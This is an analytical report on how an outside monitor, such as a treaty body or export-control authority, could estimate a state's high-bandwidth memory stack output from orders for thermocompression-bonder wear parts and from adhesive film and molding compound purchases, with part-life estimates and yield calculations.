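# Die-bonder wear parts and consumables as evidence of high-bandwidth memory output

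## What a monitor wants to measure and how HBM stacks are bonded

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor in an advanced AI chip. Manufacturers build it from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, by stacking several thin dies (chips cut from a wafer) on a base die and connecting them vertically. A "12-high" stack has twelve memory dies on its base die. Thermocompression bonders, or TC bonders, do most of the stacking, using heat and pressure to join the dies. Each placement of one die is called a bond.

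Some parts of a bonder wear out with use, mainly the heaters, nozzles and collets (the tips that pick up dies). Making the stacks also uses up materials such as adhesive film and molding compound. A factory that makes more stacks has to buy more of these parts and materials, so a monitor that can see the orders can try to estimate the factory's output. The monitor might be an international body checking an agreement on AI chips, or a government that wants to know whether its export controls are working.

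### Why HBM output matters

HBM supplies data quickly enough to keep a fast processor from sitting idle. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), HBM now accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, and every major maker of AI chips uses it, including China's Huawei. A state that is short of HBM will therefore be short of good AI chips, however many processors it can make.

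HBM is also convenient to control. Its makers produce it separately from the processor, and the two are joined only in a later packaging step, so a government can restrict the memory on its own, as the United States did in December 2024 when it limited HBM sales to China. According to AI Frontiers, only three companies account for 97% of HBM wafer production: SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. The main Chinese competitor, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), was making second-generation HBM in early 2026, comparable to what South Korean firms first made in 2016, and was reportedly working on the third generation.

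The best estimate in an AI Frontiers essay is that China will make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for some 600,000 AI chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, though the essay calls this highly uncertain. The estimate assumes eight stacks per AI chip and a 70% yield of working chips. The arithmetic (7 million × 0.7 ÷ 8 = 612,500) works only if "dies" means finished stacks. If it meant single memory dies in 8-high stacks, 7 million would make 875,000 stacks and about 77,000 AI chips. The unit throughout has to be the stack because confusing the two changes the answer by a factor of eight.

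A monitor can use a count of new stacks to estimate how fast a state can replenish any stockpile it has. Even a perfect count would not give the number of AI chips the state can build in a year, because it may also have old stacks to use. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese companies bought about 13 million Samsung stacks before the 2024 controls took effect, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

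### Why counting bonders is not enough

Bonders seem easy to count because they are large, specialized machines and the trade press follows their makers closely. *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Hanmi, a South Korean maker of TC bonders, is racing to expand output and warns that demand could exceed supply from 2027. *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* (Chiang, 2026) describes the company's TC Bonder 4, meant for HBM4, and a "Wide" model due in 2027.

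The number of bonders in a factory indicates its capacity, not its output. A bonder that took ten seconds per bond (an illustrative figure, not a measured one) could place about 3.15 million dies a year if it ran nonstop, enough for roughly 263,000 12-high stacks. At 90% utilization, meaning the share of its possible output that it actually produces, it would make about 237,000 stacks. At 30% it would make about 79,000, but a monitor counting machines would still count one bonder.

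Low utilization is plausible. A new HBM producer may lack good DRAM wafers, or its machines may stand half idle for months while it raises its yield. It may also have bought machines early because it feared new controls. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT has probably acquired enough chipmaking equipment for HBM production through 2026 or 2027. A TC bonder could also be making products other than HBM. In *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, a March 2026 white paper from the bonder maker ASMPT, Eitan recommends the company's Firebird machines for CPUs and GPUs as well as memory.

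Wear parts are useful evidence because their wear depends on use, so an idle bonder needs few new nozzles. The number of stacks made is roughly the number of parts used, times the bonds each part lasts, divided by the bonds in one stack. With invented numbers, 500 nozzles that each last 60,000 bonds account for 30 million bonds, or 2.5 million 12-high stacks. However, the number of bonds a part lasts is hard to determine, and orders can run well ahead of use. Wear also doesn't show whether a machine was making HBM or something else, since bonding processors wears out nozzles too.

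### What existing proposals say

Several proposals for verifying an AI agreement between states mention HBM. The notes to a draft treaty accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest that "a good start might be to monitor HBM production" together with the fabrication of processor dies, packaging, testing and server assembly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would track new AI chips as factories make them and put export controls on the inputs to chipmaking. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think production monitoring is feasible because only three firms make HBM. These proposals identify where to look, but they don't explain how an outsider could estimate the number of stacks from what they see.

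*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is the nearest proposal, judged by the items it names. It sketches an international register of regulated goods in three tiers. The second tier covers "critical components and consumables", such as photomasks, process gases, photoresists, and quartz and silicon carbide parts for process chambers. The third covers advanced packaging equipment, including hybrid bonding machines and equipment for producing HBM. The listed consumables are for plants that fabricate chips, and the register has no entry for the wear parts of machines that stack memory or for the films and compounds that go into a stack. Inspectors would use the register to look for undeclared transfers and mismatched inventories, not to calculate output from the quantities.

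*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) comes closer in its reasoning. In one of its scenarios, a state truthfully declares its chipmaking machines but under-reports what they produce, exploiting the gap between capacity and production. The paper proposes putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, checking the factory's purchases for undeclared manufacturing materials, and continuously monitoring what leaves the site. For undeclared factories, it suggests watching suppliers' sales. The method in this report applies the same reasoning to nozzles and film. The paper applies it to fabrication plants, though, and monitors purchases only to spot ones that should not be there.

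Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list tracking raw materials and component parts among their building blocks, rate its feasibility as medium, and expect it to need one to three years of work. They also include audits of factory inventories and financial intelligence on purchases of relevant materials. They question whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking, and leave the details to future work. A bonder's heater is a much more specialized product than a process gas, so this concern is weaker here, but it remains while the same machines also bond processors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) relies on inspectors inside the chip plants, who would not need evidence from spare parts if they could read the production log.

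Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies of eight proposals into tables, and no row is about spare parts or consumables. This doesn't prove that the proposals leave them out, because the tables merge similar policies into broad categories, and one of the eight proposals contains the register with its tier of consumables. Still, none of the proposals above suggests counting bonder wear parts or packaging materials to estimate HBM output. There also seems to be no published test in which someone used this method to estimate a factory's output from its orders and compared the estimate with the known output.

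*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes unilateral verification, such as satellite imagery and intelligence work, from cooperative verification, in which the state under examination helps to demonstrate its own compliance. A monitor could use part orders in either. Suppliers could report their sales under a treaty, or an intelligence service could piece them together without anyone's consent, though with more gaps.

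### One die on its way into a stack

Before bonding, the factory grinds the finished DRAM wafer thin, fixes it to sticky tape and cuts it into dies, which stay on the tape. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports analysts' estimates that the dies are roughly 50 micrometers thick in 12-high stacks and around 30 in 16-high ones. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling*, which covers an August 2026 talk by SK hynix's Jaesik Lee, gives about 50 micrometers for 16-high stacks. At either thickness, silicon bends and cracks easily, so the parts that touch it have to be smooth, clean and flat.

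During pick-up, when nothing is heated yet, an ejector under the tape pushes the die upward with small pins or blocks so that the tape starts to peel away. The collet then comes down from above, grips the die by vacuum and lifts it off. The collet's tip may be rubber, resin, ceramic or carbide.

The die then moves to the bond head, the assembly that will hold, align, heat and press it. If its contacts face the wrong way, the machine turns it over during the transfer. The bond head has a pulse heater at its lower end, a ceramic heater that can warm up and cool down within seconds. The nozzle, a flat tip with vacuum openings, is below the heater and holds the die from this point on. Suppliers also sell nozzles as "attachments" and "bond tools", so a search for orders needs to include all three names.

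The bonder then aligns the die with the stack below. Cameras find reference marks on both, and the bond head shifts and turns until the marks line up. Eitan gives the traditional placement accuracy as better than 2 micrometers and the target for future machines as better than 0.8 micrometers. The die also has to be level. ASMPT specifies that its contact surfaces stay parallel to within 3 micrometers over a width of 33 millimeters, and a chipped edge or a film of residue on the nozzle makes this tolerance hard to meet.

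Then the head lowers the die onto the stack and presses down, and the heater switches on. The solder on the contacts melts a little above 220 °C, but the heater has to get much hotter because heat is lost on the way through the nozzle and the die. For the Firebird, Eitan lists temperatures of up to 400 °C and forces from 0.1 to 300 newtons, which at the top is about the weight of 30 kilograms. The heater then switches off and cools while the head holds the die in place. Once the solder is solid, the nozzle releases its vacuum and the head rises.

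Each cycle makes one bond, so a 12-high stack takes at least twelve cycles, and more if the machine discards dies along the way. A collet can make more picks than the nozzle makes bonds, because a die that fails inspection after pick-up never reaches the stack. The collet touches the die when it is cold, and the nozzle touches it when it is hot. The heater warms the die through the nozzle, and the ejector normally touches only the tape.

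### Three ways of joining the dies

What happens under the bond head depends on the process, and so does the work that each bond demands of the parts.

In thermocompression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF), the factory lays an adhesive film on the wafer before cutting it, so each die carries its own piece of film. Heat softens the film, pressure brings the contacts together through it, the solder melts, and the film hardens and fills the gap. Each bond is complete when the head lifts. Eitan lists good control of warping and gap height as advantages of the process, and slow throughput, high cost and poor heat conduction as disadvantages. Samsung and Micron rely on TC-NCF, according to TrendForce. It is the easiest case for a monitor because each die puts the heater and nozzle through one full hot cycle and uses up one die's worth of film.

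In mass reflow with molded underfill (MR-MUF), the bonder places all the dies of a stack, perhaps tacking each one with a little heat, and then an oven melts all the joints at once. A molding compound then flows into the gaps and encloses the stack. The compound carries heat away well, but heating a complete stack makes warping harder to control. SK hynix uses this process, and Tom's Hardware reports that in August 2026 it had 12-high HBM4 in mass production and was having customers qualify a 16-high version. MR-MUF requires as many placements as TC-NCF but probably strains the bonder's heater less, because the oven joins the dies. A monitor should therefore not assume that a heater lasts as long on an SK hynix line as on a Samsung line. Film orders also can't be used to estimate the output of a factory that uses no film.

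Hybrid bonding uses no solder or film. The factory polishes the surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, brings them into contact so that the insulating areas stick, and then heats the assembly so that the copper contacts grow together. The bonder has no solder to melt, so it doesn't need a pulse heater, and in *wafer-to-wafer* versions it doesn't pick up single dies. Most of the method would therefore stop working after a switch to hybrid bonding, but the date of that switch keeps moving back. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to adopt hybrid bonding for HBM4 memory* reported Samsung's plan in 2025. But the HBM4 standard, which the standards body JEDEC had released that April, had already made hybrid bonding less urgent by raising the permitted thickness of a stack from 720 to 775 micrometers. Lee does not expect SK hynix to use it before HBM5. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix rethink hybrid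 bonding timeline for next-gen HBM*, reports that both companies may adopt it later than expected. Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, reports that trouble with process control and cost threatens even the HBM5 date.

These processes can be combined. ASMPT is promoting a mixture in which the bonder uses plasma to strip oxide from the contacts, joins each die under heat and pressure without film, and leaves the gaps for molded underfill. Eitan reports a successful 16-high sample made with a major HBM supplier. ASMPT sells the machines, so its optimism about the process should be discounted somewhat. A factory that moved from TC-NCF to this mixture would stop ordering film but would still wear out heaters, so a monitor who tracked only film would wrongly conclude that production had collapsed.

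CXMT is the producer whose output an outside monitor would most like to know. AI Frontiers gives the generation of CXMT's HBM but not the bonding process, which the monitor has to establish before choosing which parts and materials to count.

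## How heaters, nozzles and collets wear out

To convert an order for parts into a number of bonds, a monitor has to know how many bonds each part lasts. Manufacturers publish very little about this. The only figure for heaters is a laboratory one from 2007. The two figures for tool holders, both from 2016, differ by a factor of more than sixty. No published replacement interval for nozzles, collets or ejector needles seems to fit an HBM line. But patents and engineering papers explain what damages these parts and when factories replace them, which is enough to judge which orders are worth counting.

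### The pulse heater

A pulse heater is usually a thin plate of aluminum nitride, a ceramic that conducts heat well, with an electrical heating element inside. It expands and contracts with every bond, and the repeated strain can eventually crack the ceramic or break the element. Lin modeled the stress for the American heater maker Watlow in *Advanced Ceramic Heaters* and found it about three times higher in alumina, another common ceramic, than in aluminum nitride. Later designs have kept aluminum nitride. *Thermocompression bonding apparatus and method* (Nootens, Bachelder and colleagues, 2016) describes a heater with several elements that the machine can power separately, and the supplier Cerameric sells one with a built-in temperature sensor.

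A heater that has slowed down can do more harm than a dead one, which is easy to spot because the solder doesn't melt. In *High Productivity Thermo-Compression Flip Chip Bonding*, a 2014 paper from the bonder maker Kulicke & Soffa, Colosimo, Clauberg and colleagues stacked four thin dies without underfill and got good joints only by heating at nearly 200 °C per second. At about 100 °C per second, some solder in the lower layers melted again whenever the top layer joined properly. A heater that has lost half its speed, or that runs cool at one corner, could therefore spoil stacks while seeming to work. A careful factory will probably replace it when temperature readings or electrical tests get worse, before it breaks.

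Watlow has published what seems to be the only lifetime figure for a bonding heater. The company cycled its own heaters, bars 55 millimeters long, 10 wide and 1.5 thick, between 100 and 700 °C, and a Weibull analysis (explained below) gave a mean life of about 460,000 cycles. The Tech Briefs copy of the article has the original date, January 2007, so the figure is nearly twenty years old. Lin doesn't say how many heaters were tested or what counted as a failure. The definition of failure matters if factories retire heaters for being slow.

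The test was harsher than bonding in its temperature swing, which was 600 degrees. Colosimo and colleagues ran their bonding tool between 60 and 280 °C for a film process, a swing of 220 degrees. But their tool heated at 200 °C per second, while Watlow's heaters heated at a little under 150 °C per second at the power used in the test, and fast heating also strains the ceramic. Lin also doesn't mention any pressing force, which a heater in a bonder has to apply. On balance, a heater on an HBM line probably outlasts 460,000 bonds, but nobody has published by how much. A range of 200,000 to 2 million bonds is a reasonable assumption, though it is based on a single measurement.

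The strain on a heater also depends on the bonding process. With film, the bond head has to cool to about 80 °C before it takes the next die, because a hotter head could melt the film onto the pick-up tool. Without film, it can stay as hot as 200 °C. Colosimo and colleagues also measured a cycle between 160 and 280 °C, a swing of only 120 degrees. A heater on a line without film is therefore strained less over the same number of bonds, probably least of all in MR-MUF.

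### The tool holder

The tool holder connects the hot end of the bond head to the rest of the machine. It can crack because its hot side expands with each bond while its cool side hardly moves. Hugo Pristauz of Besi, a Dutch maker of bonders, reported in 2016 that one design lasted 30,000 cycles before cracking, while another lasted over 2 million.

At an illustrative pace of ten seconds per bond, 30,000 cycles take three and a half days and 2 million take more than seven months. No factory would tolerate for long a holder that cracked twice a week. The lower figure therefore seems to reflect a design fault that had to be fixed, and a monitor shouldn't treat it as a normal part life. Nobody seems to have published a newer value for either figure.

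A cracked holder may let the tool tilt, so the die bonds well along one edge and poorly along the other. Factories probably replace holders when they crack or when the head fails a check for level. Factories may also order other bond-head parts for reasons unrelated to wear. Electronics Media's *Die attach machine capability for micro electromechanical systems package* (2021) describes engineers replacing the guides, a cable and a motor coil in an old bonder's head so that it could handle a new product.

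### The nozzle

The hot nozzle presses hard on every die. The top force in thermocompression is at least ten times the 0.5 to 30 newtons that Chip Scale Review (2022) gives as enough for most work in fan-out packaging, another way of mounting dies. A nozzle has to carry heat quickly and stay flat under thermocompression loads, which favors a hard ceramic much like the heater's. With use, its face can wear unevenly, its edges can chip and its vacuum openings can clog, resulting in tilted dies, cracked dies and open joints.

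On a line that uses film, residue may well force a nozzle's replacement before abrasion does. Colosimo and colleagues warn that when dies are thinner than about 100 micrometers, excess underfill can creep past the edge of the die and foul the bonding tool. HBM dies are half that thickness or less. The researchers expected the problem mostly with paste, but to some extent with film too.

Cleaning largely determines how long a fouled nozzle stays in service. In the patent application *Die Bonder And A Method Of Cleaning A Bond Collet*, Leung, Lee and Chong (2015) describe operators who stop a flip-chip bonder up to five times an hour, wipe the tool with solvent and a cloth, and judge by eye whether it is clean. The tool, which they call a "bond collet", sits on the bond head and does the nozzle's job. In their invention, the machine wipes the tool after a set number of bonds and then inspects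 it with a camera. If the camera still shows a problem, the machine wipes the tool again or calls the operator. Scrubbing and wet chemicals can damage pick-up tools, according to another patent document, *Pick And Place Machine Cleaning System And Method*.

*HANMI*, a page by the distributor DKSH, lists contamination inspection and "film assist bonding" among the features of Hanmi's TC bonders. Film assist bonding usually means running a disposable film between the nozzle and the die to keep residue off the nozzle. For the same output, a factory that does this will buy fewer nozzles than one that doesn't, but it will also buy the film.

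So a factory mostly replaces nozzles on inspection, and two factories with equal output may set different limits. The nearest measured analogue is wafer testing, where fine needles touch the contacts of each die. Olalia (2016) recorded maximum needle lives from 57,063 to 790,022 touches, although the manufacturer had promised a million. The analogy is loose, because probe needles are thinner than nozzles and are not heated to 280 °C, but it shows how much the life of one kind of contact part can vary in use and fall short of its specification. The nozzle range of 50,000 to 1 million bonds is assumed, and is about as wide. The 60,000 bonds in the invented example of 500 nozzles is near the bottom of that range.

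"Bond tool" on an order or customs form could mean a bare ceramic tip or the whole heated assembly, and the two have different service lives. On the TC bonder described in Besi's *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, the bond tool has a built-in heater, cooler and temperature sensor.

### The collet

The Japanese collet supplier Orte Corporation recommends rubber tips to avoid scratches and carbide tips to resist wear and heat. A factory handling dies 50 micrometers thick has good reason to prefer rubber tips, which presumably wear out sooner.

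ASM Assembly Automation's patent *Collet mounting assembly for a die bonder* (2012) says that how often collets are replaced depends on their material and how much a factory uses them, and that some need replacing "many times in a day". This variation is a difficulty for a monitor, and the patent doesn't say how many picks a collet lasts. It also says that overtightening the mounting screws can damage the bond head, so frequent collet changes may lead to orders for other parts.

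Abrasion and debris cause most of the damage to collets, but heat can damage them too. The collet holds the die during the handover to the bond head, and if the head is still too hot, the film on the die can soften and stick to the collet. If the die has no film, the collet's own heat tolerance limits the head to about 200 °C during the handover. A worn or dirty collet tip leaks vacuum, so the machine drops dies or picks them up crooked. SMTnet describes the same problem with the nozzles that place components on circuit boards, and suggests measuring tip length to decide when maintenance is due.

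Nobody appears to have published how many picks an HBM collet lasts. If a machine made one pick every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, and used five collets a day, each would last about 1,700 picks. A clean line with good tips might get a hundred times as many. An assumed range of 2,000 to 200,000 picks reflects this uncertainty but is almost useless for calculating output. Orders are also hard to compare, because Orte will reuse a customer's metal shank and replace only the resin tip, so one factory may order 1,000 tips where another would order 1,000 whole collets.

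### The ejector needle

An HBM line may not use ejector needles. *Thin and Rectangular Die Bond Pick-Up Mechanism to Reduce Cracking* (Rahman and Nayan, 2020) reports that the usual method of pushing a die off its tape with needles doesn't work for dies 75 micrometers thick or less, because the needles start hairline cracks in the underside. The bonder's monitoring system doesn't detect these cracks, and they usually show up in the electrical test, after the die is in a finished package.

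The engineers tested dies 75 micrometers thick and about four times as long as wide. In five production lots made with needles, 81% to 97% of units passed the electrical test. The engineers opened five failed units from each lot and found cracked dies in 22 of the 25. They then replaced the needles with fixed pillars, heated to about 110 °C to soften the tape while a vacuum pulled it away from the die. In three trial lots of 50 units each, every unit passed after temperature cycling, and none of the 15 they opened had a cracked die. The trials were small and the dies weren't memory chips, but HBM dies are thinner and should crack more easily.

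Bonder makers have had alternatives to ejector needles for years. *Control and monitoring system for thin die detachment and pick-up* (Yip, Chan and colleagues, 2012) describes a patented method that withdraws the support from under the die in stages, and Chip Scale Review shows a needle-less ejector from ASMPT. The sliding parts of such an ejector rub against the tape and must wear a little, but their service lives don't seem to be public.

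Factories that do use needles replace them one at a time. Royce's *DE35-ST Operating Instructions*, the manual for a die-sorting machine, tells the operator to find the needle that needs replacing and to check the rubber seals for wear. Royce also requires the needles to be level to within a thousandth of an inch, which is about 25 micrometers, or half the thickness of an HBM die.

### From part life to order rate

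Even a correct mean life doesn't settle how many parts a factory will order. Engineers usually describe the spread of failures with the Weibull distribution, in which the share of parts that have failed after x cycles is

F(x) = 1 − exp[−(x/η)^β]

The scale η is the number of cycles by which 63% of the parts have failed. The shape β describes how the risk of failure changes with age. If β is below 1, parts fail mostly when new, because of defects or bad installation. If β equals 1, an old part is as likely to fail in its next cycle as a new one. If β is above 1, the risk grows with age, as expected of parts that wear out. Omron's *プログラマブルコントローラ（ＰＬＣ）の予防保全のおすすめ* (2003), a maintenance guide for industrial controllers, divides a product's life into the same phases of early, random and wear-out failure.

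The Weibull shape parameter, β, greatly affects how early the first heaters fail. With Watlow's mean of 460,000 cycles, a tenth of the heaters would fail within 48,000 cycles if β = 1, and within 243,000 if β = 3. Lin doesn't give β for heater life. The article does give a "Weibull modulus of 11", but that number describes how much the strength of the ceramic varies between samples. Using it in the formula for life would lead to the unsupported conclusion that nine heaters in ten last beyond 390,000 cycles.

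If a factory runs steadily and replaces heaters only when they fail, the number it uses in the long run is the number of bonds divided by the mean life, whatever the shape of the life distribution. Factories often depart from this pattern. Omron advises replacing parts shortly before the wear-out phase begins, because an unplanned stop costs more than a spare part. The table shows how this and two other departures affect orders, using Watlow's mean and an assumed β of 3.

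| Situation | Replacement heaters per 100 million bonds |
|---|---|
| The factory replaces heaters only when they fail | 217 |
| As above, but one new heater in ten fails at once | 242 |
| The factory replaces every heater at 200,000 bonds, or sooner if it fails | 507 |
| 1,000 new heaters make their first 100,000 bonds each | 7 |

A monitor who saw 507 heaters and multiplied that number by the mean heater life would infer 233 million bonds, more than twice the true number. Knowing the factory's maintenance schedule would remove most of that error. The schedule is probably in the service manual, so it might be easier to learn than the mean life.

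The last row is the dangerous case because new bonders arrive with new heaters fitted, so a new factory can make many bonds before it needs spares. At ten seconds per bond, a heater makes its first 100,000 bonds in less than twelve days and reaches its mean life in 53. The delay before orders for spares reflect output therefore lasts less than two months at full speed, but up to about half a year at 30% utilization. The first heaters then start to fail at roughly the same time, and orders may briefly overshoot.

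### When a design change looks like a change in output

Halving a part's life doubles the orders for it, just as doubling output would. Pristauz's tool holders are the extreme case, since a factory making 100 million bonds would need about 3,300 of the weaker design but fewer than 50 of the stronger. A monitor who didn't know about the redesign would see orders drop by 98% and might report that production had almost stopped.

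Less dramatic changes are more likely, and harder to notice. A factory might install automatic cleaning and get more bonds from each nozzle. It might stop using film and subject its heaters to a smaller temperature swing. A supplier can also change the replacement schedule it recommends to all its customers. DISCO, a Japanese maker of machines for cutting and grinding wafers, has done this at least twice. In *流量コントローラ 定期交換のお願い* (2015), DISCO asked customers to replace a water-flow controller every five years instead of waiting for it to break. In *ショックアブソーバの定期交換（3 年）のお願い* (2019), it introduced a three-year interval for shock absorbers that had had no schedule. If a bonder maker sent out a similar notice, orders for parts would jump without any increase in the number of stacks made. Because the intervals are in years, an idle machine would get new parts as often as a busy one.

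New products can also force factories to replace nozzles and collets before they wear out, because these parts normally have to suit the size of the die. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor to Launch Wide TC Bonder* reports that memory makers are developing "Wide HBM" with larger DRAM dies. A factory switching to it would probably need a full new set of nozzles and collets immediately, and would throw away old ones with most of their life left.

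If output doubles, orders for heaters, nozzles and collets should all roughly double, each after its own delay. If orders for only one part change, a redesign or a new maintenance rule is a more likely explanation. A new die size would change orders for both nozzles and collets but might not affect heater orders. Telling these cases apart requires order data for at least two parts, preferably from different suppliers.

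### Which parts to count

The table ranks the five parts by their overall value to a monitor. Only the Watlow and Besi lifetime figures are published, and the rest are assumptions.

| Rank | Part | Life | Follows the number of bonds | Specific to HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pulse heater | 460,000 cycles in Watlow's test; 200,000 to 2 million bonds assumed | Closely | Fairly; other stacked chips use it too |
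| 2 | Nozzle | 50,000 to 1 million bonds assumed | Moderately; depends on cleaning and inspection | Very, if the monitor knows the die size |
| 3 | Tool holder | 30,000 or over 2 million cycles, depending on the design (Besi) | Closely, once the design is known | Fairly |
| 4 | Collet | 2,000 to 200,000 picks assumed | Loosely | Weakly; ordinary die bonders use collets too |
| 5 | Ejector needle | No useful estimate | Not at all on a needle-free line | Hardly |

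Heaters rank first because each bond puts them through one thermal cycle, and cleaning can't restore a cracked ceramic. But chipmakers also use TC bonders for other kinds of 3D packaging, The Elec reports, so a heater order doesn't always indicate HBM work. Hanmi sells the TC Bonder 4 as dedicated equipment for HBM4, according to Evertiq's *Hanmi Semiconductor launches TC Bonder 4 for HBM4* (2025). If its heater fits no other machine, an order for that heater is strong evidence of HBM work, much stronger than an order for a generic aluminum nitride heater.

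Nozzles and heaters are better used together. A nozzle's dimensions can distinguish a DRAM die from a processor, which a heater's often can't, while heater orders give the rough number of bonds. If nozzles wear out sooner than heaters, their orders would be more frequent and give a quicker signal. But nozzle orders are a less reliable guide to the number of bonds, because a factory can extend a nozzle's life by cleaning it more carefully and has to replace the whole set when the die changes.

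The tool holder might rank higher if Besi or one of its competitors published how long its current designs last. But if the good design is now standard, a holder lasts so long that a small factory would order only a handful each year, and one accidental breakage would noticeably change the estimate. Factories may buy collets by the thousand, but their life is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, so a large order could reflect either high output or soft rubber that wears out quickly.

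## Films and other materials used up with each stack

A 300-millimeter wafer takes the same area of adhesive film however well the factory maintains its machines. Factories can't reuse the film or make it last longer by cleaning. This makes it easier to estimate output from film than from heaters or nozzles, whose service lives are uncertain by a factor of ten or more. A new bonder comes with a heater but no film, so film orders should start as soon as production does.

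The wafer's size and the factory's recipe determine how much film each wafer uses. The main uncertainty is yield, because the factory covers bad dies with film as well as good ones. Outsiders can't easily learn the yield, but it can't vary nearly as much as the life of a collet.

### How the film gets into a stack

Film for HBM is a thin layer of partly hardened resin, usually epoxy, between protective sheets. In TC-NCF, a laminating machine peels off one sheet and presses the film onto the side of the wafer that has the solder bumps. Gentle heat helps the resin flow around the bumps, and a vacuum keeps air from getting trapped between them. A saw or laser then cuts the film and silicon together. The film hardens during bonding, and Eitan notes that this removes the need for a separate underfill step.

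The film must be thick enough to fill the gap but thin enough to let the bumps touch. PCIM's *Resonac increases capacity to produce materials for AI Chips* describes a thickness tolerance of less than a micrometer. The right thickness depends on bump height, which has been falling. 이 (2026), in *TSMC, HBM 패키징 당분간 '마이크로범프'…협력사에 5μm 숙제*, gives bump heights of 15 to 25 micrometers for HBM3E and close to 10 for HBM4.

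Film thickness differs between generations of HBM, so an order that states the thickness hints at the generation. A monitor should also count film by area, not weight. A factory that moved from HBM3E to HBM4 might buy half the weight of film for the same number of stacks, but the area would hardly change unless the dies also changed.

### Film area per stack

The calculation starts with the size of one die. Patsnap, a patent-data company, gives 121.0 square millimeters for Samsung's HBM3 and HBM3E. This is a second-hand figure, but errors in die size turn out not to matter very much. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

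D ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

where d is the usable diameter and A the area of a die. The first term is the number that would fit if the edge wasted nothing, and the second subtracts the dies that the edge cuts off. Assuming that the outer 3 millimeters of the wafer are unusable, d is 294 millimeters and the formula gives about 500 dies. (The lanes between the dies, where the saw runs, would lower this by a few percent.)

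The film covers the whole wafer, or 70,686 square millimeters, so each whole die accounts for about 141 square millimeters of film. Only 121 of these end up in a stack. The other 20 are lost at the edge. For finished stacks, the area is

film per good stack = n × W ÷ (D × y × s)

where n is the number of memory dies in a stack, W is the film area on one wafer, y is the share of dies good enough to stack, and s is the share of started stacks that pass the final test. The base die needs no film of its own, so n is 12 for a 12-high stack.

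The yields in the table are assumptions, though the 50% case has some support. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026), a conference roundup from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the yield of Samsung's newest DRAM process at only around 50% in 2025, though it has been improving. Samsung uses that process for HBM4, so combining that yield with the older die size is only an illustration. The larger die size is the midpoint of an unsourced estimate of 145 to 150 square millimeters in Backlist's *HBM4E die size points to a memory supply bottleneck through 2030*.

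| Case | Film per good stack (mm²) | Good stacks per m² of film |
|---|---|---|
| 12-high, 121 mm² dies, no dies or stacks fail | 1,700 | 589 |
| 12-high, 121 mm² dies, 90% of dies and 90% of stacks pass | 2,090 | 477 |
| As above, but only 50% of dies pass | 3,770 | 265 |
| 16-high, 121 mm² dies, 90% and 90% pass | 2,790 | 358 |
| 12-high, 147.5 mm² dies, 90% and 90% pass | 2,580 | 388 |

A monitor who used the wrong die size from this table would be off by less than a quarter, but one who assumed that 90% of dies passed when only 50% did would overestimate output by 80%. If y could be anywhere from 50% to 95% and s from 60% to 95%, a square meter of film would be enough for between 177 and 532 stacks, a factor of three. A new producer is probably near the bottom of that range and should climb as it gains experience, so its output could double without any increase in film orders.

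The factory tests dies while they are still on the wafer, so it can reduce this loss by scrapping the worst wafers before laminating them. The dies that get film will then have a better yield than the DRAM process as a whole. The formula should use the yield after this sorting, which may be noticeably higher than the figures analysts publish.

The quantities are small. At 90% for both yields, a million 12-high stacks need about 2,100 square meters of film. At 10 micrometers thick, that is 21 liters, not counting the protective sheets. The 7 million stacks that AI Frontiers expects from China in 2026 would need about 9,800 square meters if they were 8-high, the dies were the size of Samsung's and the producer used film at all.

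If a factory cuts round pieces of film from a continuous strip, the corners go to waste, so it has to buy at least 27% more film than the area of its wafers. Orders for pieces that the supplier has already cut to wafer size are much easier to interpret, since each piece means one wafer, or about 34 good 12-high stacks at the same yields. If an order is given only in rolls, the monitor can't convert it to wafers without knowing the rolls' width and length.

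Film isn't exclusive to HBM. Eitan also recommends TC-NCF for advanced packages that place or stack other kinds of chips close together. Still, a supplier that makes film to a customer's thickness and tolerance will usually know what the film is for.

### Molding compound and flux

For MR-MUF, the equivalent calculation gives a volume of compound. Filling 12 gaps of 10 micrometers under dies of 121 square millimeters takes about 15 cubic millimeters, ignoring the space the bumps occupy. This calculation is less reliable because the compound also encloses the stack, and the factory molds a whole base wafer of stacks at once.

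If there is half a millimeter of compound on each side of a stack and the molded layer is 0.8 millimeters deep, the same formula for dies per wafer gives about 417 stacks on a base wafer. Each stack then uses about 63 cubic millimeters of compound, four times the volume in its gaps. If the layer were 0.9 millimeters deep, each would use 80. The factory grinds off the excess afterwards, so the amount of compound used can't be determined from a finished stack, a problem that doesn't arise with a film recipe.

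Taller stacks don't necessarily need more compound either. Tom's Hardware reports that SK hynix's 16-high HBM4 has gaps half as high as the 12-high version. If the 12-high gaps are 10 micrometers, the 16-high stack has 80 micrometers of gap in total against 120 in the 12-high one, so it takes a third less compound to fill. (The outlet's figure of around 50 micrometers for the 16-high dies must be rounded up, because sixteen such dies would be 800 micrometers thick before adding any gaps, and the limit for the whole stack is 775. Dies of about 40 micrometers would fit.)

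A million stacks, at 63 cubic millimeters of molding compound each, would use 63 liters, or perhaps 130 kilograms. Chipmakers enclose most ordinary chips in molding compound, so this amount would be too small to notice in the purchases of any large packaging company. A monitor would have to know the exact grade that the HBM line uses. Compound for HBM has to flow into gaps of 10 micrometers or less, so it needs much finer filler particles than usual. Orders for such a grade would be worth tracking.

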